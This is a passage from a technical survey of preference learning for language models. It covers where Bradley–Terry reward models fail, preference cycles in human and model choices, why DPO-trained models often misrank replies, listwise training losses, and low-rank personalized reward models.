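Bradley–Terry fits exactly if a developer draws the chosen reply from one source and the rejected reply independently from another. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. The score therefore describes the two sources, and it matches what people want only if the first source produces what they prefer. The replies are not independent if the developer makes each chosen reply by editing the rejected one, which Pukdee and colleagues regard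 as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model.

They also prove what the fit converges to when no Bradley–Terry model matches. Apart from constants, the usual loss equals

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right],$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the true choice probability, $q_{ij}$ is the model's prediction, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The bracket measures the mismatch for one pair and is zero only when the prediction is right. Fitting therefore returns the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If an exact fit exists, the weights don't matter, because every bracket can be zero at once. Otherwise the model has to accept errors somewhere, and it accepts larger ones on rare pairs.

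More data doesn't remove this mismatch. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no utilities fitted them, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that model in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data.

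### Differences that people overlook

A misfit doesn't have to mean that someone's values are confused. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that it can also arise when a person has stable utilities but notices some differences more easily than others. A fluent reply may contain a serious error that a hurried reader misses. The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory about how people divide limited mental effort. The logarithm of the odds that someone chooses $i$ over $j$ is

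$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j),$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much attention reaches the difference that matters and $\eta_{ij}$ covers habits such as picking the first reply. An even split can mean that two replies are equally good or that people can't see the difference between them, and Bradley–Terry always assumes the former. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no habits, it only rescales the utilities. If attention varies between pairs, the log-odds around a loop generally don't add up to zero, and no utilities reproduce them.

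Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C but can barely see A's advantage over either. One version of the example has these numbers:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | How often the better item wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

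Every majority agrees with the true order. But if each pair appears equally often, the fitted utilities are 0.99 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A. B beats C by a much wider margin than A does, and this outweighs A's narrow lead over B.

A developer can reverse the learned order by changing how often people see each pair. If A and B appear together twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted utilities become 1.10 for A and 1.00 for B. The order reverses when A and B appear together about 1.4 times as often. The choice probabilities stay the same, and one person's answers are enough to produce the effect.

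Choice frequencies alone can't separate utility from attention and habit. If habits can take any value, every set of utilities fits the data. Even without habits, any utilities that rank the more often chosen option higher in each pair will fit, because attention can account for the size of each majority.

Limited attention also weakens the earlier rule that the most informative questions have nearly even odds. With known attention, one answer carries information $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about the utility gap, so a tenth of the attention gives about a hundredth of the information at the same odds. A method that selects near-even pairs may ask people about differences they can't see, when they would learn more from extra time or help checking the replies.

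Xing looked for cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. Even the best-fitting utilities left 4.2% of the weighted squared variation in the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and at least 4.2% in fewer than 1% of cases. The departure from Bradley–Terry is therefore real but small. After a correction for noise, the best fit loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The cycles may not come from limited attention, because pooling different voters and prompts can also create them.

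### Margin and connectivity

Even when Bradley–Terry fits exactly, some datasets reveal the order much faster than others. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to the margin, which is the true utility gap between two replies, and to the connectivity of the comparisons. The learned order of a pair is right whenever the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself. This leads to a lower limit on accuracy for any threshold $k>0$:

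$$\text{accuracy}\ge P(\text{margin}\ge k)-\frac{C_n}{k^2\lambda}.$$

The error term $C_n$ shrinks with more comparisons and grows with the flexibility of the reward model. Connectivity, measured by $\lambda$, is low if two scoring functions could agree on nearly all the compared pairs but disagree about the replies in the test. When every item has its own free utility, $\lambda$ is zero if the comparison graph splits into unconnected parts, and small if only a few comparisons link the parts. With a linear reward, $\lambda$ is small when the compared replies hardly differ along some combination of features.

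In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order fixed but spread the scores evenly. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but the advantage faded as more data came in. Connectivity fell when the rejected replies were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected replies to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

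They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
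| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity may explain why it did better than the two safety-focused datasets, which had larger margins. But HH-RLHF had slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences.

### Do language models' own choices follow one order?

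Researchers also fit utilities to the choices that language models make. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a Thurstone-type model. Each outcome has its own average utility $\mu$ and its own variance $s^2$, which gives

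$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}\right).$$

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided every pair. The fitted utilities also matched larger models' choices more closely. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow. They then used the utilities to calculate exchange rates and found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order, so it is more sensitive to a poor fit than a ranking is.

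The preprint *Incoherent Values?* retested 100 of these outcomes by creating better and worse versions of each, such as ten minutes of stronger or weaker happiness. Language models put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 97.3% of the time. The models also chose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator. They should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one, but the results followed this rule only 59.5% of the time on average. Some reversals may be due to chance, since the published example used 20 trials per version.

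#### Testing for a single order

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran a stricter test on seven open-weight models. Each of four tasks had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the models chose which joke was funnier, which city was more populous, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should hit (the "Moral Machine" task). The researchers repeated every comparison with four prompts and both presentation orders.

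They sorted the items by Borda count and measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. To see how much of the shortfall could be due to noise, they fitted a flexible curve that turns differences in Borda count into choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every case, and it remained so when they analyzed each prompt and presentation order separately. In these separate analyses, the typical excess per triple ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

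Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single order with noise can explain the choices. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it assumes that noise has the same distribution for every item, which Mazeika and colleagues' model doesn't assume. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. A then beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and A beats C only 59% of the time. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity, even though the choices come from a single order of average utilities. The test also approximates utilities with Borda counts. Both studies can be right, because majorities can form few cycles even when the probabilities don't fit Bradley–Terry.

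#### Several orders in one language model

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that a language model contains several orders and draws one of them for each answer. In their mixture model, order $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and its own utilities, and a coin toss decides some answers:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(u_{ik}-u_{jk})\right].$$

The fitted model could include up to five orders, called components, and their effective number accounts for unequal weights. Two equally common components count as 2. Human answers to the Moral Machine had components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which count as 2.6. The largest prioritizes children and pregnant women, while the second favors doctors and executives over them.

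| Language model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

*The fitting algorithm did not converge properly.

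Factual questions also produce several components, so having several doesn't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in the largest. The researchers call this structured confusion.

The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. It was compared only with single-utility models, so the result doesn't rule out other explanations of the misfit. The component counts are less certain than the predictions. Four fits didn't converge, several estimates are close to the limit of five, and on artificial data the method recovered five components less accurately than four or fewer. It also failed when most answers were random, or when there were many components with similar orders.

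In eight cases the method selected a single component even though the earlier test had rejected a single order. One component with coin tosses always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so these fits do not explain the detected violations. The mixture can also miss real disagreement. It treats each answer as a separate draw, so two equally common and exactly opposite orders would cancel out, as they do with one answer per person.

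#### Cycles that no mixture can produce

A mixture of orders can produce a cycle, but only up to a limit. Any single order agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Whatever the weights, therefore,

$$p_{AB}+p_{BC}+p_{CA}\le 2.$$

An equal mixture of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB reaches the limit of 2, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each. In the 70% cycle, these three probabilities add up to 2.1, so no mixture of orders can produce it.

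Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of limit in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven principles such as loyalty and fairness. They read the choice probabilities from the models' outputs instead of estimating them from repeated answers, which eliminated sampling noise. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, but only 13 could have come from a mixture of orders.

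The choices looked much more orderly once Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then passed both tests. Gemini's choices had failed the mixture test in all 12 sets but passed it on average. Some of this improvement is legitimate, because averaging over both presentation orders cancels a habit of picking the first option. But averaging also combined different violations, and for several models the resulting order matched none of the individual sets. Pooling can therefore hide inconsistency as well as create it. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so their choices might be more consistent in ordinary use.

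### Remedies and what they cost

An analyst who suspects a misfit can count wins without a model, allow several orders, or use a model that permits cycles. The methods treat the two three-item examples differently:

| Method | The 70% cycle | Xing's example, with equal numbers of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Three-way tie | B first |
| Counting wins | Three-way tie | B first |
| Mixture of orders | No exact fit | Exact fit, with several orders |
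| General preference model | Exact fit, with no best item | Exact fit, with A beating both others |

#### Models that allow cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each reply a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers $(a,b)$ per reply, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$a_i b_j-b_i a_j.$$

If each reply is an arrow with coordinates $(a,b)$, the formula $a_ib_j-b_ia_j$ equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the cycle, since $\sigma(\sin 120°)$ is about 70%. If $b$ is 1 for every reply, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, which is Bradley–Terry. With enough numbers per reply, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. It also processes each reply only once, while earlier models of this kind had to read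 every pair together.

On four datasets with artificial cycles, Zhang and colleagues' model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry got 50% to 63% right. A ranking can match at most two of the three choices in a three-item cycle, or 67%, so Bradley–Terry was close to the maximum for a single ranking on three of the datasets. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, replacing Bradley–Terry with their model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

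The benefit for training was less clear. In all 12 comparisons, language models trained with the general preference model beat a reference model more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry. But they also wrote longer replies, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

A more flexible model also needs more data when a utility does exist. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model with a method that estimates each pair separately, using the same number of labels. With $K$ replies, separate estimates have a limit on the error that is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt K$, because a reward model combines all $K-1$ comparisons that involve a reply. Training can exploit these larger errors. Zhang and colleagues' model shares information between pairs, so its disadvantage may be smaller.

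A general preference model also lacks the single score that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a two-player game defined by the preferences, as in Nash learning. In the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each reply a third of the time, since any fixed choice loses to another reply. In Xing's example, the solution is to always give A. But the model learns what people choose, including the effects of what they overlook, so allowing cycles doesn't correct a majority that a habit has reversed.

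Some methods keep utilities and add a separate part for cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes this for training language models. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does the same for comparisons in general, and reports that ignoring cycles does the most harm when the data record only wins and losses. If the data also record the size of each win, and all pairs are compared equally often, an ordinary fit can recover the part that utilities explain.

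#### Mixtures and win counts

A mixture is easier to interpret than a general preference model because each component is an ordinary ranking. However, it needs many answers per pair and a lot of computation. Chawla and colleagues set aside four processor cores for 8 to 24 hours per fit. The developer also has to decide which component to follow, or how to combine them.

Counting wins is the simplest remedy, and in the earlier simulations it remained reliable when Bradley–Terry's assumptions failed. It doesn't estimate the size of utility gaps, and it can't score a reply that nobody has compared. It also still ranks B above A in Xing's example, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. Copeland's rule uses only the majority result for each pair, so it puts A first however often each pair appears. It needs enough answers about every pair to establish the majority, and it still returns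 a three-way tie for the 70% cycle.

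## Do language models trained on preferences learn the ranking?

In 2022, the InstructGPT team trained a language model on human preferences indirectly. They split labelers' rankings into pairs and fitted a reward model to the pairs. The language model never received a ranking, only the reward model's scores for replies it had just written.

Many later studies keep only the best and worst replies from each ranking, as Tang and Feng note in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025). DPO trains the language model directly on such pairs, so it seems natural to expect the trained model to rank replies as people do.

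### Ranking accuracy

A language model gives every possible reply a probability, and these probabilities put any set of replies in order. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which

$$\pi(y_w|x)\ge\pi(y_l|x),$$

where $y_w$ is the reply people preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Random guessing scores 50%.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the leading open models of the time scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, they tested four models trained with DPO or RLHF, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B. All four scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

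Length explains part of this. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token lowers it, and people often prefer the longer reply. If one reply has 30 more tokens than another, each with a probability of 37%, those tokens alone make it about ten trillion times less likely. When Chen and colleagues removed this penalty by comparing the average log-probability per token, the four models scored 53% or 54%. But models don't write replies according to that average, so the adjusted score is a weaker measure of their behavior.

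### Why the loss can fall while the order stays wrong

In DPO, a reply's utility is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. A model can therefore assign the preferred reply a higher utility than the rejected one and still be less likely to produce it.

Let $c=\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\big)$ be the starting model's lean toward the losing reply. The DPO loss for the pair is

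$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}+c\right]\right).$$

The two replies are in the right order when the logarithm inside the brackets is at least zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the order is right exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair with $c=10$ changes order only when its loss falls to 0.31. The 30 extra tokens produce a lean of $c=30$, and the loss then has to fall to 0.05.

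The training signal also weakens. Its strength is proportional to the probability, under DPO's utilities, that the losing reply is preferred, which falls from 50% at the start to 5% by the time a pair with $c=30$ changes order. Meanwhile, the average loss keeps falling as training widens the gap in pairs that were in the right order from the start.

Chen and colleagues tested how often this happens by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly when the loss on held-out data was lowest. The rankings improved substantially only with longer training, which overfitted the data. The experiments used a single dataset, although the formula applies to any.

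Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, the ideal result of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the less popular of two replies starts out 100 times as likely as the other, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If 70% of people prefer the more popular reply, ideal training makes it 48 times as likely as the less popular one. If only 60% prefer it, the less popular reply is still about 1.7 times as likely after training.

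Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate how well the four models could have done. The median estimate was 19 to 59 percentage points above the actual score, depending on the model and how they treated length. The estimates may be too high, because they treated a preference as almost certain whenever all of a pair's raters agreed, which can happen by chance when there are few raters. Still, most of the shortfall is probably real, since the order was also hard to change in the training runs.

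### What later work adds

Some researchers have designed methods around this limit. *FocalPO* (2025) starts from the finding that DPO can't correct misordered pairs, so it concentrates training on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that the two methods can have different goals when the ideal RLHF model leaves a pair in the wrong order, as in the example where 60% of people prefer one reply. The DPO loss for a recorded pair always falls as the winner becomes more likely, so DPO keeps pushing the winner up, while RLHF would stop with the loser ahead. Answers from the 40% who disagree would counteract this, but most datasets have only one answer per pair.

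DPO can teach a simple preference well. In *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers trained 50 versions of Qwen3 8B, each to choose one particular item, such as a bolt cutter, from four or five options. After training, the versions chose their item 88% of the time on average, up from 27%, even when the other options were new. This is an easy case because the starting model chose at close to chance and had no strong preference to overcome.

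Ranking ordinary replies remains much harder. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, collected five replies to each prompt from language models of different abilities and ranked them with a reward model. They checked whether newly trained models' average log-probabilities per token gave the same order. Qwen2.5 7B ordered 67.9% of pairs correctly before any preference training, 68.5% after training on full rankings with a version of DPO, and 70.0% with the best method they tried. That method reproduced the full order of all five replies 5% of the time, compared with 3% before training and 0.8% by chance.

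These scores are higher than those from 2024, but the test was easier. Haldar and colleagues discarded lists in which some replies were nearly tied. Even before that, the weakest of the five sources had written the lowest-ranked reply 80% of the time. The results still support Chen and colleagues' main point, because the order after training depended mostly on the order before it.

### How a list enters training

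The 68.5% comes from a version of DPO for rankings, which the original DPO paper sketched in an appendix, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) mentions. The derivation replaces each utility in the Plackett–Luce formula with DPO's utility. The sum over all possible replies, $Z(x)$, cancels at every stage of the ranking, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) explains. For $K$ replies numbered from best to worst, the loss is

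$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{l=k}^{K}e^{s_l}},\qquad s_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)}.$$

This is ordinary DPO when there are two replies, but with more it distributes the training signal differently than separate pairs do. At the start of training on four replies, all the $s_k$ are zero, and the list loss pushes them by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, from best to worst. The six separate pairs push them by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The list loss pushes the worst reply down harder than it pushes the best one up because the worst reply loses at every stage.

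#### Replies that tie

A full ranking has to put one reply above another even when the two are equally good. If a language model writes eight solutions to a math problem and three are right, any order among those three is arbitrary, but the list loss still trains the model on it.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid this with a method called GraphDPO. They draw an arrow from each reply to every reply that is strictly worse and leave tied replies unconnected. If $W_i$ is the set of replies worse than reply $i$, its loss is

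$$\ell_i=-s_i+\log\Big(e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in W_i}e^{s_j}\Big),$$

and the total is the average over all replies that beat at least one other. Each reply competes only with those below it. In one of their examples, two of eight programs pass every test, three pass 60% of the tests and three pass none. This gives 21 arrows, while a strict ranking would also impose an order on the seven tied pairs. If there are no ties, the losses add up to the Plackett–Luce loss.

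Mult-DPO, another method for data with several levels of quality, treats the order within a level as unknown. According to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), its loss is an upper bound on the Plackett–Luce loss that results from allowing every order within a level.

#### A different loss for rankings

Haldar and colleagues keep the ranking but replace the Plackett–Luce formula. In one version of their method, the loss raises $\sigma(s)$ for each reply when it wins a pair and lowers it when it loses one. It gives more weight to high places in the ranking and to pairs that are far apart. They prove that the ideal result puts DPO's utilities in the right order. The probabilities also follow that order if $\beta$ is small enough for the utility gaps to outweigh differences in the starting model's probabilities. Training on lists therefore faces the same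 obstacle that Chen and colleagues described for pairs.

### Do lists beat pairs?

Three studies compared ordinary DPO with a Plackett–Luce loss on the same ranked replies.

| Study and model | Measure | Pairs used by DPO | DPO | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Rank correlation | All 10 from five replies | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Haldar and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Rank correlation | All 10 from five replies | 0.448 | 0.453 |
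| Tang and Feng, Llama 3 8B | Win rate, adjusted for length | Best and worst of five | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| Tang and Feng, Llama 3 8B | Win rate, adjusted for length | All 7 that the top two places imply | 33.0% | 40.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Grade-school mathematics | Best and worst of eight | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Competition mathematics | Best and worst of eight | 82.7% | 82.3% |
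| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Programming | Best and worst of eight | 68.4% | 68.8% |

A rank correlation of 1 means two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's reply to a competing reply.

Haldar and colleagues make the cleanest comparison between training on lists and training on pairs. They trained both versions for the same number of steps, with 16 lists or 160 pairs per step, so both used the same amount of ranking data. The list version did slightly better at all three model sizes. The choice of loss made a larger difference, since their own method reached a correlation of 0.165 when used to train the smallest model. The margins of error include variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from testing on only 369 prompts.

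#### Tang and Feng's test

Tang and Feng generated five replies to each of about 64,000 prompts and had a reward model rank them. Their Plackett–Luce version used only the top two places. It won 47.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers before adjustment for length, while DPO won 40.2%. The adjustment removed this advantage, so longer answers probably account for much of it.

Splitting the top-two rankings into all seven pairs gave the worst result and took 11.5 hours of training, compared with 3.5 hours for the lists and 1.5 for single pairs. Repetition may have contributed to the poor result, as it did when InstructGPT's reward model overfitted.

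Their best method used a form of the Mallows model, in which the chance of an answer depends on the order of the replies, not the size of the gaps between them. It won 51.2% of comparisons when trained on only the best of five replies, 53.0% when trained on the top two, and 51.1% when trained on the full ranking. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, these results don't show that ranking the remaining replies helps. The Mallows version won 48.7% even with only the best–worst pair, so most of its advantage over DPO came from the loss function rather than longer lists.

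#### GraphDPO's test

GraphDPO did better than both methods in the table, scoring 92.4% on grade-school mathematics, 87.4% on competition mathematics and 72.9% on programming. Adding a known correct solution to each group raised these scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

In the two mathematics tests, every answer was either right or wrong, so the only ranking to learn was right above wrong. GraphDPO probably outperformed the Plackett–Luce method there because it doesn't rank tied answers against each other. A test with only two answers per problem supports this explanation. GraphDPO scored 88.8% and the Plackett–Luce method 86.7%, although their losses are identical when one answer is right and the other wrong. The losses differ only when both answers are right or both are wrong, because GraphDPO then skips the problem. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may also have contributed.

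Liu and colleagues didn't test DPO on the full set of pairs that match a right answer with a wrong one. Those pairs would also avoid false orderings, so the experiment doesn't show that GraphDPO beats DPO when both are trained on the same information.

They also report that GraphDPO's improvement over the starting model on programming problems grew with the number of quality levels, from 16.8 points with two levels to 36.2 with four or more. But the last group contained only 13 problems. Any method might improve more on those problems, and they didn't report the same breakdown for DPO.

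#### Was the amount of labeling the same?

Within each study, both methods started from the same judged replies, but in the best–worst comparisons DPO discarded most of the judgments. That test is fair for a developer who already has full rankings, but it favors lists for one still deciding what to ask people, because naming the best and worst of eight replies takes less work than ranking them all. A fairer test would give DPO judgments on more prompts, collected in the time saved.

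More replies per prompt also require more judgments. GraphDPO's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 88.8% with two answers per problem to 92.0% with four, but only to 92.4% with eight. A program can easily check twice as many answers, but a person could have twice as much to read.

Two of the three studies used reward models to rank replies, and the third used automatic checks of answers and programs. None used human rankings. Unlike people, reward models and automatic checks apply the same rule every time and aren't subject to fatigue as lists get longer. The studies therefore show how to train on an existing ranking, but not whether developers should collect longer rankings from people.

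### Should the order of probabilities matter?

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and compared its ranking accuracy with its win rate, using GPT-4's judgments of 500 replies to calculate the win rate. Both rose early in training. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out data was still improving. In a second experiment, they varied the starting model's influence on the loss, and the two measures moved together more closely when that influence was strong.

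*AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy to track training progress because measuring it costs much less than collecting new judgments, and it predicts performance while the model stays within a certain distance of the starting model. Ranking accuracy is less reliable for choosing between finished models. In Haldar and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5 1.5B, one version of their method had a rank correlation of 0.154 and won 70% of comparisons with the starting model, while another had a correlation of 0.129 but won 81%.

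Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate should be the standard evaluation. They prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that accounts for both what people prefer and how often each reply occurs. Ranking accuracy ignores how often replies occur, so a model can rank two given replies correctly while giving each a probability near zero, and then write something else.

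Suppose everyone prefers reply A to B and B to C, and a rival model always writes B. One model writes A 35% of the time, B 33% and C 32%. It ranks all three pairs correctly and wins 51.5% of comparisons with the rival, counting ties as half. A second model writes A 45% of the time, B 50% and C 5%. It ranks A and B in the wrong order, yet it wins 70% of comparisons because it rarely writes C, the worst reply.

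The DPO loss can be misleading in the same way. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath with three possible replies, a model with a loss of 0.78 has a higher win rate than one with a loss of 0.51. Better data wouldn't remove this mismatch, because it occurs even when the exact preference probabilities are known and the comparisons use newly written replies.

The argument for win rate is convincing when the purpose is to write good replies, because users see what a model writes and not how it would rank two texts. But win rate depends on the rival model and on whose preferences count. Like a majority vote, it also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one reply to another.

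The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of training method. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, Tang and Feng's best list method won 37.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts, and DPO won 32.6%. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, they won 25.8% and 25.9%. Finding out which method people would prefer requires asking people to compare the finished models' replies, which none of the three studies did.

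## How few questions are enough to fit a new user?

A developer who knows who gave each answer could fit a separate reward model for each person. But nobody will answer the thousands of questions each model needs, and Shirali and colleagues add that individual reward models are expensive to train and store. Far fewer questions are enough if people differ in only a few ways. The developer first learns those dimensions from many people's answers, then describes each new user by a short list of numbers.

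### Shared scores and personal weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward of user $i$ as

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a base reward function, shared by all users, that scores a reply on one aspect, such as conciseness. The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ is how much user $i$ cares about that aspect. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two replies' base scores, the user prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\lambda_i^\top\Delta)$. This is the linear reward model again, but with perhaps six weights per person instead of 4,096.

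The idea comes from recommender systems, which describe each user and each item by a few numbers instead of estimating a utility for every pair of user and item. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapt this to language models, which have too many possible replies to list. They replace the numbers for each item with a function that computes a reply's base scores from its features. They call the result a low-rank reward model because, in mathematics, a low-rank table is one that a few numbers per row and column can reproduce.

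In the first stage, the developer fits the base functions and the training users' weights together by maximum likelihood. The data determine only their products, so doubling every base score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, as does mixing the base functions and adjusting the weights to match. A base function therefore needn't correspond to a trait we can name, although GPT-4 could label some of Shenfeld and colleagues' functions, such as "Informal vs. Formal". The joint fit can also settle on a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues start it from a standard factorization of the table of answers and penalize large weights. Without these steps, their results varied much more from run to run.

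In the second stage, a new user answers some questions, and the developer estimates only that user's weights while keeping the base functions fixed. This is ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns, so the fit can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The penalty on large weights still matters, because a few perfectly consistent answers would otherwise push the estimates to infinity.

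### Three answers in two dimensions

Suppose there are two base functions, one for brevity and one for friendliness, and a new user gives them weights $a$ and $b$. If the user makes no mistakes, each answer rules out every pair of weights on one side of a line:

| Question | User's choice | Weights ruled out | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long, equally friendly | Short | $a\le 0$ | 1/2 |
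| Friendly or formal, equally long | Friendly | $b\le 0$ | 1/4 |
| Short and formal, or long and friendly | Short and formal | $a\le b$ | 1/8 |

Only weights with $a>b>0$ remain. The developer can now predict that this user will prefer a reply that is two units shorter and one unit less friendly, because $2a-b$ must be positive. The developer can't yet predict whether the user will prefer a reply that is one unit shorter and two units less friendly, which is true only if $a>2b$, so that comparison would make a good fourth question. There is no need to ask whether a short, friendly reply beats a long, formal one, because the first two answers already imply that it does.

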